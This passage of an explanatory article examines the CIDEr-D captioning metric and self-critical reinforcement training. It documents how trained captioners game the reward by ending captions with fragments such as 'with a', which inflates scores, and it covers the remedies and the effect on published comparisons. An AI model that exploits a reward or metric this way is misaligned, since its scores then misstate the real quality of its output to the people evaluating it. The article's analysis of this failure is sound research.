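The plain caption in the worked example has ten n-grams and each reference has 18, so an n-gram that occurs once in both has a share of 1/10 in the caption and 1/18 in the reference. Clipping to the smaller share would remove 44% of the credit for such a match, although the caption repeats nothing, and the plain caption would score 1.53 instead of 2.73. The padded caption is as long as the references, so it would still score 4.02, and adding "with a" would raise the score by 162% instead of 47%. The released code uses plain counts, which avoids this penalty on short captions and the larger gain from padding.

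The published formula divides by zero for n-grams that no reference contains. The code treats them as if they occurred in the references for one image, which gives them the maximum weight. A misspelled word in a caption therefore lowers the score as much as a correctly spelled word that is wrong for this image and occurs in the references for only one other image.

### Synonyms, truth and unfinished sentences

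CIDEr-D treats two different words as unrelated, even if they mean the same thing. If the plain caption in the worked example becomes "a black hound running", its score falls from 2.73 to 1.22 because it loses the match on "dog" and every longer match that includes the word.

"A black cat running" also scores 1.22. Neither "hound" nor "cat" occurs in the dataset, so they have the same weight and match nothing. The calculation doesn't use the image, so it can't distinguish the "hound" caption, which is a fair description, from the "cat" caption, which is false.

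In the goat example from Labbé and colleagues, the highest-scoring caption, "a woman speaks and a goat bleats", appears to get the speaker wrong. Four of the five references say that a man is speaking, and the fifth says "a person". That caption scored 1.259, while "a man speaks and a sheep bleats", which gets the animal wrong instead, scored 0.344. The difference depends on which words and longer word sequences happen to match, because neither CIDEr-D nor SPICE measures how serious a mistake is.

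The weighting also does not depend on whether the sentence is finished. Hu, Cavicchioli and Capotondi (2023) point out in *A request for clarity over the End of Sequence token* that a captioner can build an incomplete sentence from individually correct n-grams. When CIDEr-D is used as a training reward, one remedy is to add an end token to every caption and reference and treat it as another word. Hu and colleagues attribute the remedy's effect to the end token having a higher weight than function words such as "a" and "with".

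If the frequency count includes the end token, the formula gives the token alone a weight of 0, because every reference contains one. Longer n-grams, such as "ball" followed by the end token, do have weight, and they reward a caption for ending as a reference does. If the frequency count leaves the token out but the reward includes it, the code treats the token as unseen and gives it the maximum weight.

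Adding an end token does not always make the complete sentence score higher. If every sentence in the worked example has one, and it is counted in the frequencies, the plain caption scores 2.38 and the padded one 3.46. The padded caption still scores higher because no reference ends in "running", so the plain caption gains nothing from ending there.

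## What happens when a captioner is trained on its own test score?

Training a captioner on CIDEr-D has typically raised its CIDEr-D score by 10 to 15 points, and usually its scores on other metrics too. But when the reward didn't account for where the sentence ended, about half of the captions stopped mid-phrase, and some of the gain came from those fragments.

### Self-critical training, step by step

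A captioner writes one word at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary and to an end token, which marks the end of the caption. Ordinary training, called cross-entropy training, gives the captioner the beginning of a human caption and adjusts the captioner to make the next word of that caption more probable. The captioner is therefore trained to continue only human text, although in use it has to continue its own, including any mistakes. The training goal also differs from the score researchers will later report.

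Putting the score in place of that goal isn't straightforward. Ordinary training depends on knowing how a tiny change in the captioner's parameters affects the goal, and a tiny change usually leaves the chosen words, and so the score, exactly as they were. Reinforcement learning gets around this by trying out captions and making the high-scoring ones more probable. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, introduced the version that became standard in captioning, often shortened to SCST. It starts with a captioner that has already had cross-entropy training and repeats these steps:

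1. Write a default caption for a training image by taking the most probable word at each step, as the captioner would in a test.
2. Write another caption by drawing each word at random according to its probability, so that a word with a probability of 20% comes up one time in five.
3. Score both captions against the image's references with CIDEr-D.
4. Subtract the default caption's score from the sampled caption's score.
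5. If the difference is positive, make the sampled caption more probable. If it is negative, make the sampled caption less probable. A larger difference leads to a larger change.

In symbols, the captioner's parameters move in the direction

[r(s) − r(d)] × ∇ log p(s)

Here s is the sampled caption, p(s) is its probability, d is the default caption and r is the score. The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the parameters that raises log p(s) fastest.

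The subtraction matters because CIDEr-D is never negative. Without it, every sampled caption that scored above zero would become more probable, and training would rely on good captions gaining more than bad ones. That works on average, but the individual steps are very noisy. Subtracting the same number from every reward reduces the noise without changing the average step, because the probabilities of all possible captions add up to 1 and can't all rise together. Earlier methods trained an extra model to estimate a suitable number, whereas self-critical training uses the score of the captioner's own default caption, hence the name.

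The difference in step 4 applies to the whole caption. If a sampled caption scores higher than the default because it ends in "with a", training makes every token in it more probable, including the end token after "with a".

### Higher scores on every metric

Rennie and colleagues took a simple captioner that receives one summary of the whole image and trained it on each of the four common metrics in turn. The table gives its scores on the 5,000 COCO test images.

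| Training | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 90.9 | 28.6 | 52.3 | 24.1 |
| Then on CIDEr-D | 106.3 | 31.9 | 54.3 | 25.5 |
| Then on BLEU | 94.4 | 33.2 | 53.9 | 24.6 |
| Then on ROUGE-L | 97.7 | 31.6 | 55.4 | 24.5 |
| Then on METEOR | 80.5 | 25.3 | 51.3 | 25.9 |

Each metric was highest for the captioner trained on it. Training on CIDEr-D also raised the other three metrics considerably, and training on several metrics at once gave no better overall results. CIDEr-D therefore became the usual reward.

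A small part of the 15.4-point gain was available without reinforcement learning. Beam search, which keeps several partial captions at each step instead of only the most probable next word, raised the cross-entropy captioner's score from 90.9 to 94.0. It did not improve the score of the captioner trained on CIDEr-D.

Training a captioner on METEOR raised its METEOR score by 1.8 points but lowered its score on every other metric, with CIDEr falling by more than 10 points. METEOR weights recall heavily, so it rewards adding unlikely guesses to a caption. That could explain the result, but the paper doesn't report caption lengths, so the explanation is unconfirmed. The captioner trained on CIDEr-D came within 0.4 points of the METEOR-trained captioner's METEOR score and also improved on the other metrics.

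A combination of four more advanced captioners, trained in the same way, scored 114.7 on the COCO server. The previous best was 104.9, and human captions had scored about 85. Since few people would prefer these captions to human ones, a gain on this scale can't be read as a gain in quality. The four metrics that rose all reward words shared with the same references, so their gains aren't independent evidence either.

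### Captions that end in "with a"

Rennie and colleagues report in an appendix that when their reward ignored the end token, fragments such as "with a" and "and a" were "dominating the metric gains". This happened even though CIDEr-D includes clipping and a length factor to prevent gaming.

Those defences failed because clipping only limits credit for repetition, and the length factor can reward the fragment. "With a" occurs in many references, so a caption that uses it once gets full credit for it. The length factor favours adding it if the caption would otherwise be a word or two short.

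In *Consensus-based Sequence Training for Video Captioning*, Phan, Henter and colleagues (2017) report the same problem with video captions. Their trained system produced captions such as "a woman is talking to a" and "a girl is applying makeup to her". They suspected that the captioner had trouble predicting the end token, while pairs such as "to a" were common enough in the references to affect the reward.

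Guo and colleagues measured how common the fragments were on COCO and how much they affected the scores. They trained two captioners with the self-critical method, a plain one and one with attention, which lets it weight parts of the image differently for each word. Broken endings appeared in 46.4% of the plain captioner's captions and 43.7% of the other's. They then deleted the fragments and scored the captions again.

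| Captioner | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, cross-entropy | 89.8 | 28.0 | 51.7 | 24.2 |
| Plain, self-critical | 101.8 | 31.2 | 53.1 | 24.6 |
| The same, fragments deleted | 96.1 | 30.3 | 52.9 | 23.9 |
| Attention, cross-entropy | 95.1 | 29.2 | 52.8 | 24.8 |
| Attention, self-critical | 105.7 | 32.3 | 53.8 | 25.2 |
| The same, fragments deleted | 100.8 | 30.8 | 53.1 | 24.1 |

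Self-critical training raised the plain captioner's CIDEr score by 12.0 points, and deleting the fragments removed 5.7 of those points, almost half. The attention captioner lost a similar proportion of its gain. Deleting the fragments also erased the METEOR gains and left both captioners below their cross-entropy versions.

If fragments had earned nothing, the captioner might have written something else in their place, so these figures don't show that half of what self-critical training achieves is always illusory. A fair comparison needs a captioner trained without the incentive. Guo and colleagues provided one, and a later study provided another kind.

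Captions that break off mid-phrase can outscore human ones on CIDEr. Li, Chen and Liu (2019) give two examples in *Meta Learning for Image Captioning*. For a photograph of a fire hydrant, "a red fire hydrant in the snow with a" scored 257, while a person's caption, "a fire hydrant and sign covered in snow", scored 210. For a photograph of a bathroom, "a bathroom with a toilet and a sink and a" scored 180, while a human caption scored 105.

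### Limiting the captioner to known word sequences

Guo and colleagues' remedy restricts which words the captioner can choose during training. They listed every four-word sequence that occurred at least five times in the COCO training captions. Each word the captioner samples must form one of these sequences with the three words before it. Another version uses three-word sequences.

The rule can prevent broken endings if the end token counts as the last item of a run. People almost never end a caption with "skateboard on a", so the run "skateboard on a" plus end token isn't on the list. A captioner that has written those three words must follow them with a word that people have used there.

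The rule cut the number of available words from more than 9,000 to 56 on average. Training was almost twice as fast, partly because the team also sampled ten captions at a time and learned from the best one. Neither captioner produced any broken endings. With runs of four words, the plain captioner scored 96.7 on CIDEr and the attention captioner 102.0. These scores were only slightly higher than those of the self-critical captioners after the team had deleted their fragments.

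The list considers only the last few words, so it also blocks good sentences that contain an unusual sequence of words. The team then replaced it with a small neural language model, which estimates how likely each next word is given the whole sentence so far, and excluded words whose probability fell below a threshold. The plain captioner reached 99.4 and the attention captioner 105.9, again without broken endings. The attention captioner's score was slightly above the 105.7 that the unrestricted captioner had reached with broken endings. On the COCO server, though, the restricted captioner still scored lower than the unrestricted one, at 104.3 against 109.3.

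The team also had ten volunteers compare captions for 200 test images, with at least five volunteers judging each image. Each comparison showed, in random order, one caption from the attention captioner restricted to known four-word runs and one from the unrestricted version. The volunteers preferred the restricted captioner's caption 400 times and the unrestricted captioner's 251 times, and they rated the two about equal 349 times. The restricted captioner had the lower CIDEr score, but volunteers chose its caption in 61% of the comparisons where they had a preference.

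The preference is clear, though perhaps weaker than the share of broken captions would suggest. Volunteers may have rated some pairs "about equal" because both captions were bad, and they could reasonably have chosen an unfinished caption that named the right objects over a finished one that didn't. They never compared the restricted captioner with the cleaned-up captions, so we can't tell from the vote whether the restriction improved anything besides the endings.

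### Counting the end token as a word

Rennie and colleagues had already found a simpler remedy, which was to count the end token as a word in CIDEr-D. They report that this "completely resolved" the problem. Phan and colleagues did the same for video and report that it substantially prevented incomplete sentences.

Including the end token works because references hardly ever end in "a". A caption that stops at "running with a" then contains three extra sequences that match nothing: "a", "with a" and "running with a", each followed by the end token. Because no reference contains them, they get the maximum weight and noticeably lower the similarity.

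The invented four-image dataset from earlier shows the effect. The references for the first image are "a dog running with a ball" and "a black dog on the grass". The table gives CIDEr-D scores, on a scale from 0 to 10, with the token either included in both the captions and the frequency counts or left out of both.

| Caption | Token left out | Token included |
|---|---|---|
| a black dog running | 2.73 | 2.38 |
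| a black dog running with a | 4.02 | 3.46 |
| a black dog running with a stick | 3.46 | 3.01 |
| a black dog running with a ball | 4.82 | 4.92 |

Only the caption with the correct noun gains from including the token, and the unfinished caption still beats the one with the wrong noun. Without the token, naming the ball scores higher on average than stopping at "with a" only if the guess has more than a 41% chance of being right. Including the token lowers that threshold to 23%.

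On this account, a captioner leaves a caption unfinished because guessing the next noun is too risky. Li and colleagues also show captions for a different bathroom photograph, whose references mention a shower. The caption that stopped at "a toilet and a sink and a" scored 1.87 (here the sum of CIDEr and SPICE), and another captioner's version, which ended in "and a shower", scored 2.46. A captioner that couldn't tell a shower from a bathtub might still score better by stopping at "and a". Nobody has tested whether captioners break off where they are least certain of the noun.

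Rennie and colleagues add that training must reward the first end token in a sampled caption and nothing after it. If that token earns no reward, the captioner doesn't learn to finish and writes run-on sentences. Rewarding words after the token encourages text that would never appear in use, because the captioner stops writing at the first end token.

### The same captioner with and without the token

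The appendix gave no figures for the token's effect, and many later projects left the token out. Hu and colleagues measured the difference in 2023. They trained a Transformer, the type of neural network used in most current language models, on COCO with cross-entropy for 8 rounds and then on CIDEr-D for 20.

A program can include or omit the token in two places. One is the reward, where the token is or isn't part of the captions and references. The other is the frequency table from which CIDEr-D takes its n-gram weights. The four combinations gave these results:

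| | Token in the frequency table | Token not in the frequency table |
|---|---|---|
| Token in the reward | Standard score, no broken endings | Lower score, broken endings |
| Token not in the reward | Lower score, broken endings | Higher score, broken endings |

Including the token in only one place therefore produces both broken captions and a lower score. The paper doesn't explain why. Most published code either includes the token in both places or omits it from both, so Hu and colleagues focused on those two versions.

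They repeated the comparison with four random seeds, which set the captioner's starting values. For each seed, both versions started from the same cross-entropy-trained captioner, so the token was the only deliberate difference between them. The table shows CIDEr-D scores on the test images.

| Seed | Token included | Token omitted | Broken endings when omitted | Token omitted, fragments deleted |
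|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128.4 | 131.2 | 48.3% | 127.8 |
| 2 | 129.0 | 130.9 | 49.3% | 127.4 |
| 3 | 129.0 | 131.0 | 50.3% | 127.5 |
| 4 | 129.1 | 130.7 | 50.4% | 126.8 |
| Average | 128.9 | 130.9 | 49.6% | 127.3 |

Omitting the token raised the score by about 2 points on average. Even the lowest score without the token, 130.7, was above the highest score with it, so chance is an unlikely explanation. On the validation images, the average gain was 2.8 points. A system combining the four captioners trained without the token still produced broken captions 50.2% of the time. It scored 134.9, compared with 133.0 for the combination trained with the token.

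After the fragments were removed, the ranking reversed in every test run, and the captioners trained without the token scored about 1.5 points lower than the others. Hu and colleagues conclude that omitting the token hinders meaningful descriptions. The result fits that conclusion, but deleting a caption's last words also shortens it, and the length factor could account for part of the deficit.

Of the broken captions, 89.8% ended in "a". The rest ended in words such as "the", "with", "of" and "and". A few ended in "on", and some of these might pass as English, but Hu and colleagues count phrases like "a street with a bus on" as broken. The share of broken captions grew during training until it settled at around half. The team could not find a simple rule for which captions ended in a fragment.

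Hu and colleagues provide the best evidence on what causes broken endings. They changed only whether the reward included the end token, and the broken endings appeared or disappeared depending on that choice. Guo and colleagues show that captioners trained on CIDEr-D can produce many broken endings, but they don't report whether their reward included the token.

### Published scores that aren't comparable

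A difference of two points matters because competing captioners from the same period often differ by less than that. To find out how the token would affect existing systems, Hu and colleagues retrained three of them from their public code.

| System | Images | Token included | Token omitted | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AoANet (2019) | Test | 127.6 | 131.0 | 3.4 |
| AoANet (2019) | Validation | 126.2 | 130.3 | 4.1 |
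| X-Transformer (2020) | Test | 131.8 | 133.5 | 1.7 |
| X-Transformer (2020) | Validation | 130.1 | 132.3 | 2.2 |
| ExpansionNet (2022) | Test | 143.7 | 145.3 | 1.6 |
| ExpansionNet (2022) | Validation | 143.0 | 145.7 | 2.7 |

AoANet and X-Transformer were leading systems in successive years. In these runs, X-Transformer, the newer system, scored 4.2 points higher on the test images when both included the token. Omitting the token from AoANet alone would have narrowed the gap to 0.8 points without improving its captions.

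The team then checked how 25 captioning systems published from 2018 to 2022 handled the token. Twelve followed the standard method, eight omitted the token from both the reward and the frequency table, and the team couldn't find code for the other five. They classified the systems mainly by reading code, because half of the captions are complete even without the token, so a few samples in a paper wouldn't show which method a system used.

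All eight systems that omitted the token date from 2020 or later, and they make up half of the 16 systems from those years with available code. The four earlier systems with available code all followed the standard method. The practice had therefore spread, although Rennie and colleagues had warned against it at the start. The omission is easy to overlook in code, and researchers who copy a working program also copy its reward. Two of the eight systems are listed with the same code repository.

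Some of the eight are among the highest-scoring in the audit, such as GRIT at 144.2. Their designs may still be good, since GRIT's lead over many rivals was much larger than the usual effect of the token. But small score differences between the two groups don't show which captioner is better. Public code can also change after publication, so the classification is only as reliable as the match between the code and the published scores.

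Hu and colleagues propose that papers report a short signature stating how the reward was computed, which their Python library, SacreEOS, generates. The signature lists, in order, the treatment of the end token, the reward metric and its settings, the baseline subtracted from the reward, and the library's version. One example lists "STANDARD", CIDEr-D, a σ of 6 and an average baseline. The idea comes from SacreBLEU, which generates similar signatures for BLEU scores in machine translation.

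Researchers can create the signature by answering a few questions, so it works for older systems and those without public code. The library can also compute the reward and produce the signature automatically, which is less error-prone because a wrong answer in the manual method gives a wrong signature. The library has no default and doesn't declare either treatment correct. That may have made the library easier to accept, but researchers still have to choose between better captions and a higher score, which is the choice that caused the problem.

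### Do the fragments pay through matches or through length?

Li and colleagues explain most explicitly why "with a" raises the score. They write that CIDEr penalises captions that are too short and gives little weight to common phrases, so a captioner with a short caption adds common phrases to avoid the penalty and pick up some matches. This fits the formulas, but they present it as an explanation of the endings they saw and don't test its parts separately.

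There is some direct evidence that many of the fragments matched words in the references. When Guo and colleagues deleted them from the ends of the captions, METEOR and ROUGE-L scores went down for both captioners. If the fragments had matched nothing, deleting them could only have raised these scores, because precision would have gone up and recall would have stayed the same.

It is harder to tell how much the length factor contributes. Deleting the fragments lowered the score of Guo and colleagues' plain captioner by 5.7 points averaged over all its captions, or about 12 points per broken caption, which is 12% of the average score. The same calculation for Hu and colleagues gives about 7 points, or between 5% and 6%. Against a ten-word reference, shortening a caption from ten words to eight lowers the length factor by 5%, and shortening one from eight to six lowers it by 15%. Length alone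 could therefore produce either loss, depending on how long the captions were, which neither paper reports.

*Controlling Length in Image Captioning* reports that self-critical training raised the CIDEr scores of captioners with a built-in length control but made their captions less fluent, with endings like "with a" and some repeated words. This doesn't settle the question, because having to produce a requested number of words can itself lead a captioner to pad, however the reward treats length. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would train one captioner with the length factor and one without it, both with the end token omitted, and compare the number of broken endings.

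The remedy doesn't depend on the answer. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, including the end token removed the broken endings without changing the length factor or the weights of common phrases.

### Training on CIDEr-D in 2025 and 2026

Self-critical training is still in use. *Machine Intelligence that Understands Visual and Linguistic Information and Interacts with Humans* (2026) calls cross-entropy training followed by training on CIDEr-D "standard practice" in image captioning. *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning* (2025) compares the self-critical method with a newer one that judges each sampled caption against a group of others, again with CIDEr as the reward. *MGRL-RSCC* (2026), on describing changes between satellite images, still subtracts the default caption's score but uses a broader reward and continues cross-entropy training alongside it. Most papers don't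 discuss sentence endings, but *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) does, and it trains on whole captions for a different purpose, to stop captioners from ending detailed descriptions too early.

*HIMEC* (Ashraf, Ashraf and colleagues, 2026) also describes changes between aerial images. Its reward is a simplified CIDEr-D that takes n-gram frequencies from the current training batch. With eight image pairs in a batch, and if the usual formula applies, an n-gram found with only one pair has a weight of ln 8, or 2.1, and one found with half of them has 0.69. A match on the rare n-gram then counts 9 times as much as a match on the common one. With frequencies from all 6,815 training pairs, it would count about 160 times as much. Small batches therefore make common phrases count for far more, relative to rare ones, than they do in the test score, which should make the captioner more likely to add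 them. The paper doesn't report broken endings, so it is unknown whether this happened here.

The system scored 142.8 on CIDEr-D, close to the best published results on its dataset, but only 49.0 on BLEU-4, where several recent systems scored between 62.8 and 66.7. Ashraf and colleagues rescored two of those systems with their own code, and the gap remained. They attribute it mainly to too few long matching phrases and heavy reuse of a few sentence patterns. So the general rise across metrics that Rennie and colleagues saw in 2016 isn't guaranteed.

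In *Dual-Stream Collaborative Transformer for Image Captioning*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2026) raised their captioner's score on COCO itself from 123.6 to 137.6 by training it on CIDEr-D. Neither they nor Ashraf and colleagues say, in describing their training, whether the reward counts the end token. Wan and colleagues' sample captions don't settle this. They are complete sentences, but so are half of the captions from a captioner trained without the token.

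Their results table compares the new captioner with earlier ones that, according to Hu and colleagues' audit, included the token (AoANet and X-Transformer) or omitted it (Meshed-Memory Transformer, DLCT and RSTNet). The closest single-captioner competitor, DIFNet, scored 136.2, which is 1.4 points below the new captioner. That gap is smaller than the 2 points that Hu and colleagues gained, on average, by leaving the token out.

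## Why does the score reward predictable wording?

Captioners trained on CIDEr produce safe wording even when their captions are complete. *Discriminability objective for training descriptive captions* (Luo, Price and colleagues, 2018) shows two photographs of planes. People described one as "a large jetliner taking off from an airport runway" and the other as "a jet airplane flying above the clouds in the distance". A captioner trained on CIDEr generated "a large airplane is flying in the sky" for both.

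*Speaking the Same Language* (Shetty, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2017) argues that every metric based on matching n-grams favours captions with predictable wording, because frequent n-grams are more likely to match. This holds even for CIDEr, which gives common phrases little weight and rare ones a lot, because a high weight increases both the reward for a match and the penalty for a miss. A rare phrase therefore needs almost the same chance of matching as a common one to be worth including, and common phrases reach that threshold far more often.

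### When another phrase raises the score

The following derivation does not come from a published paper. It starts from CIDEr's formula and makes three simplifications: it considers n-grams of a single length, it gives every reference a weight list of the same length, and it keeps the length factor fixed. Four quantities matter:

- A is the sum of the squared weights of the caption's n-grams.
- D is the dot product of the caption's weights with a reference's weights, averaged over the references.
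- w is the weight of a new n-gram that the captioner might add.
- p is the share of the references that contain the new n-gram.

The score is proportional to D ÷ √A. The new n-gram adds p × w² to D, because only the references that contain it contribute, and it adds w² to A whether it matches or not. The score therefore rises only if

(D + p × w²) ÷ √(A + w²) > D ÷ √A

which rearranges to

p > (D ÷ w²) × (√(1 + w²/A) − 1)

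When an n-gram's weight w is very small, the square root is approximately 1 + w²/2A, so the weight cancels out and the threshold is D/2A.

If A is 50 and D is 20, the threshold is 0.20 for a very light n-gram and 0.17 for one with a squared weight of 50. The next table uses the weights from the earlier example with 5,000 images. Its last two columns show how much the score changes when none of the five references contains the new n-gram and when two do.

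| Images with the n-gram | Weight squared | Share of references needed | Change if none match | Change if two of five match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.48 | 20.0% | −0.5% | +0.5% |
| 500 | 5.3 | 19.5% | −4.9% | +5.2% |
| 100 | 15.3 | 18.7% | −12.5% | +14.3% |
| 10 | 38.6 | 17.2% | −24.9% | +33.1% |
| 1 | 72.5 | 15.6% | −36.1% | +56.6% |

As the wording gets rarer from the top row to the bottom, the penalty for a miss grows more than seventyfold, while the share of references needed falls by only about a fifth.

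Even that small advantage for rare n-grams depends on the second simplification. In practice, a reference that contains a rare n-gram has a longer weight list, which reduces the credit for each match. Suppose a rare n-gram has a squared weight of 50, and the references have a squared length of 50 without it and 100 with it. Its threshold then rises from 0.17 to 0.22, slightly above the threshold for an n-gram with a low weight.

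### A true detail can lower the score

A captioner has no access to the references, so it has to use the expected share of references that mention a detail. The same threshold applies to the expected share because a given caption's score increases linearly with p. The expected share is the probability that the detail is correct, multiplied by the share of people who would mention it if it is.

Suppose a captioner assigns a 100% probability to a car being red, but only one writer in ten would mention the colour. The expected share is 10%, so in the example above the word "red" lowers the expected score. Suppose it also assigns a 50% probability to an animal being a dog, and nine writers in ten would name the animal. The expected share is 45%, so including "dog" raises the expected score. The metric therefore rewards an uncertain guess about the main subject more than a detail that is certain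 but that few people would mention.

Devlin, Gupta and colleagues (2015), in *Exploring Nearest Neighbor Approaches for Image Captioning*, also describe detail as a trade-off between risk and reward, and they too use a red car as the example. They say that naming the colour improves the caption if it is correct but does a lot of damage if the car is blue. CIDEr adds a second risk, that the car is red but the other writers didn't say so.

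Common phrases need much weaker evidence from the picture than rare ones do. With five references per image, an n-gram found with half of the images occurs in at least 10% of all captions, so its expected share only has to double to reach the 20% threshold. An n-gram found with 10 of 5,000 images occurs in at most 0.2% of captions, so something in the picture has to raise its expected share at least 86-fold to reach 17.2%. A captioner that recognises pictures imperfectly will often fail to find evidence that strong.

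The threshold also rises as captions improve, because an extra phrase can lower a high similarity more than a low one. If the caption and the references have weight lists of equal length, D ÷ 2A is half of the caption's current cosine similarity. A light phrase then needs to appear in 10% of the references if the similarity is 0.2, but in 30% if it is 0.6.

CIDEr's rarity weights probably still make it less biased towards bland wording than BLEU, which has no such weights. Devlin and colleagues built a captioner that finds training images similar to the new one, collects their captions, and picks the caption most similar to the others. When they measured similarity with CIDEr-D instead of BLEU, the chosen captions looked more descriptive to them. For one photograph, the choice changed from "A bedroom with a bed and a couch" to "A hotel room with two beds and a table". This fits the table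 above, in which a rare phrase that appears in two of five references raises the score much more than a common one.

### One unusual word affects ten n-grams

The derivation treats n-grams one at a time, but a captioner adds whole words. A word in the middle of a caption belongs to ten n-grams: the word itself, two pairs, three runs of three words and four runs of four. If the word is rare, all ten have high weights, because a longer run can't appear in the captions of more images than the word itself does.

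If a ten-word caption is identical to its only reference, with no repeated words and equal weights throughout, replacing the fifth word with a synonym lowers the average similarity from 1 to 0.68. Replacing the last word instead lowers it to 0.88, because that word belongs to only four n-grams. An unusual word therefore earns full credit only if the reference contains it with the same neighbours. Otherwise, it earns credit only among the single words, which make up a quarter of the score.

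Wang and Chan (2019), in *Describing like Humans*, tested how several metrics react to changes in wording. Their reference caption was "a group of people are playing football on a grass covered field". The table shows the scores of four altered versions as a fraction of the maximum.

| Change to the caption | CIDEr | SPICE |
|---|---|---|
| Moves "on a grass covered field" to the front | 0.676 | 0.941 |
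| Leaves out "on a grass covered field" | 0.482 | 0.714 |
| Uses "couple", "boys" and "soccer" for "group", "people" and "football" | 0.261 | 0.333 |
| Says that the people are watching TV | 0.072 | 0.429 |

Changing three words lowered the CIDEr score more than leaving out the location. A captioner can therefore score higher by omitting a detail when it can't reliably predict how people would phrase it. CIDEr still gave the false caption the lowest score, while SPICE scored it above the caption with the three changed words. These results come from one sentence with one reference, so the drops could be much larger or smaller for other captions.

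Filler lowers the score less. In the earlier example, an unmatched n-gram that occurs with half of the images lowers the score by 0.5%, and one that occurs with every image doesn't lower it at all. Filler can still form rare n-grams with more specific words next to it. Stock phrases such as "on the side of a street" limit this risk because the longer n-grams inside them are also common.

COCO captions make it easy for a captioner to rely on common words. Chan, Myers and colleagues (2022), in *What's in a Caption?*, counted 35,341 different words in the dataset and found that 824 of them make up 90% of the text. They also replaced every word outside this common group with a placeholder in human captions, then scored those captions against other people's captions of the same image. This changed only about one word per caption, but the scores fell by 51%. Rare words therefore raise the score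 when people agree on them, and a captioner has to predict which ones people will agree on.

### Fewer words and more repeated captions

Several teams have counted how the wording changes when CIDEr replaces cross-entropy as the training goal. Honda, Watanabe and Matsumoto compared three types of captioner on the COCO test images in *Switching to Discriminative Image Captioning by Relieving a Bottleneck of Reinforcement Learning* (2022), and Luo and colleagues compared two on validation images. Each captioner wrote one caption for each of 5,000 images. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the result for cross-entropy training first, then for self-critical training on CIDEr.

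| Captioner | Study | Different words used | Different captions written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Luo and colleagues | not reported | 2,700 → 2,242 |
| Attention | Luo and colleagues | not reported | 2,982 → 2,640 |
| Att2in | Honda and colleagues | 689 → 445 | 2,845 → 2,524 |
| UpDown | Honda and colleagues | 878 → 577 | 3,126 → 3,103 |
| Transformer | Honda and colleagues | 935 → 753 | 3,599 → 3,433 |

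All five captioners repeated themselves more after CIDEr training, and the three for which word counts are available used 19% to 35% fewer different words. Even the Transformer used less than a tenth of the 9,487 words available to Honda and colleagues' captioners. A captioner can still combine a small set of words in many ways. The number of different captions fell less consistently, by 17% for the plain captioner but by under 1% for UpDown.

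The words also became more predictable after CIDEr training. Honda and colleagues counted the words in each caption that appeared in none of its references. The Transformer averaged 2.1 such words per caption after cross-entropy training and 1.6 after CIDEr training. Human captions averaged 3.6, though this slightly exaggerates the difference because each human caption had one fewer reference to match. People's unmatched words were also much rarer. On a list of words ordered from most to least frequent, their average position was 816, compared with 130 for the CIDEr-trained Transformer.

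Captions for a single image also became less varied. Wang and Chan had captioners write ten captions for each image, calculated the CIDEr similarity between every pair, and used these similarities to estimate how many separate topics the set covered. The resulting diversity score runs from 0, when all the captions are identical, to 1, when they have nothing in common. On 100 images, the scores had a correlation of 0.62 with people's ratings of diversity.

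Human captions were far more diverse than those from a leading captioner trained on CIDEr, which wrote nearly the same caption every time. Wang and Chan also trained captioners on a mixture of cross-entropy and CIDEr. The more weight they gave CIDEr, the higher the CIDEr score and the lower the diversity. This gradual change is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison.

The way a captioner picks words after training also affects variety. Luo and Shakhnarovich (2020), in *Analysis of diversity-accuracy tradeoff in image captioning*, varied the temperature, a setting that keeps a captioner close to its most probable words when low and lets it choose more freely when high. In five captions for each of 5,000 images, a captioner trained only with cross-entropy used 1,219 different words at a temperature of 0.33 and 4,875 at a temperature of 1. Its METEOR score fell from 0.266 at the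 lower temperature to 0.214 at the higher one.

These settings couldn't undo the effect of CIDEr training. Raising the temperature made a CIDEr-trained captioner's output more diverse, but its captions were less accurate than the cross-entropy captioner's at the same level of diversity. Luo and Shakhnarovich found the same with every other method of picking words they tried. They suspect that CIDEr training concentrates probability on a few words and leaves the probabilities of the rest unreliable, so sampling more freely mostly adds mistakes.

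### Objects stay, colours go

If the derivation is right, CIDEr training should favour details that most people mention and discourage details that few people mention. Luo and colleagues broke down their captioners' SPICE scores by type of detail, which gives a rough test of this. The scores below are multiplied by 100.

| Captioner and training | Objects | Relations | Counts | Colours | Sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
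| Plain, cross-entropy | 34.0 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 9.3 | 2.7 |
| Plain, CIDEr | 35.7 | 5.2 | 1.8 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| Attention, cross-entropy | 36.4 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 11.8 | 3.7 |
| Attention, CIDEr | 38.4 | 6.2 | 8.9 | 7.2 | 2.4 |

For both captioners, the scores for objects and relations rose, while those for colours and sizes fell by more than a third. We would expect this if most writers name the main objects and only some mention their colours. The study doesn't fully test this prediction, however, because it doesn't report how many writers mentioned each detail. The colour scores could also have fallen because the captioners named the wrong colours, rather than fewer colours.

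Missing details matter most when a reader has to tell similar pictures apart. Luo and colleagues showed people a caption with two similar images and asked which one it described. Five people judged each of 1,000 pairs. At least four of the five chose correctly for 82% of the pairs with human captions, 59% with captions from the attention captioner after cross-entropy training, and 56% after CIDEr training. With random guessing, at least four would choose correctly for about 19% of pairs.

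The three-point difference between the two kinds of training could be chance. The drop was larger, from 44% to 36%, when all five people had to choose correctly. But the plain captioner didn't get worse in a smaller trial with 300 pairs. Honda and colleagues also had a program search all the test images for the one each caption described. CIDEr training lowered the share of correct first choices from 19.0% to 16.3% for Att2in, but hardly changed it for UpDown (21.8% to 21.1%) or the Transformer (26.5% to 26.6%). The loss of vocabulary is therefore clearer than any loss of useful information. Better recognition of objects may make up for some of the missing detail.

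### A metric designed for consensus

One defence of CIDEr is that it should reward predictable wording, because Vedantam and colleagues designed it to measure how typical a caption is rather than how good it is. If only one writer in ten mentions that a car is red, leaving out the colour is typical, and on this view the metric is right to prefer captions that leave it out.

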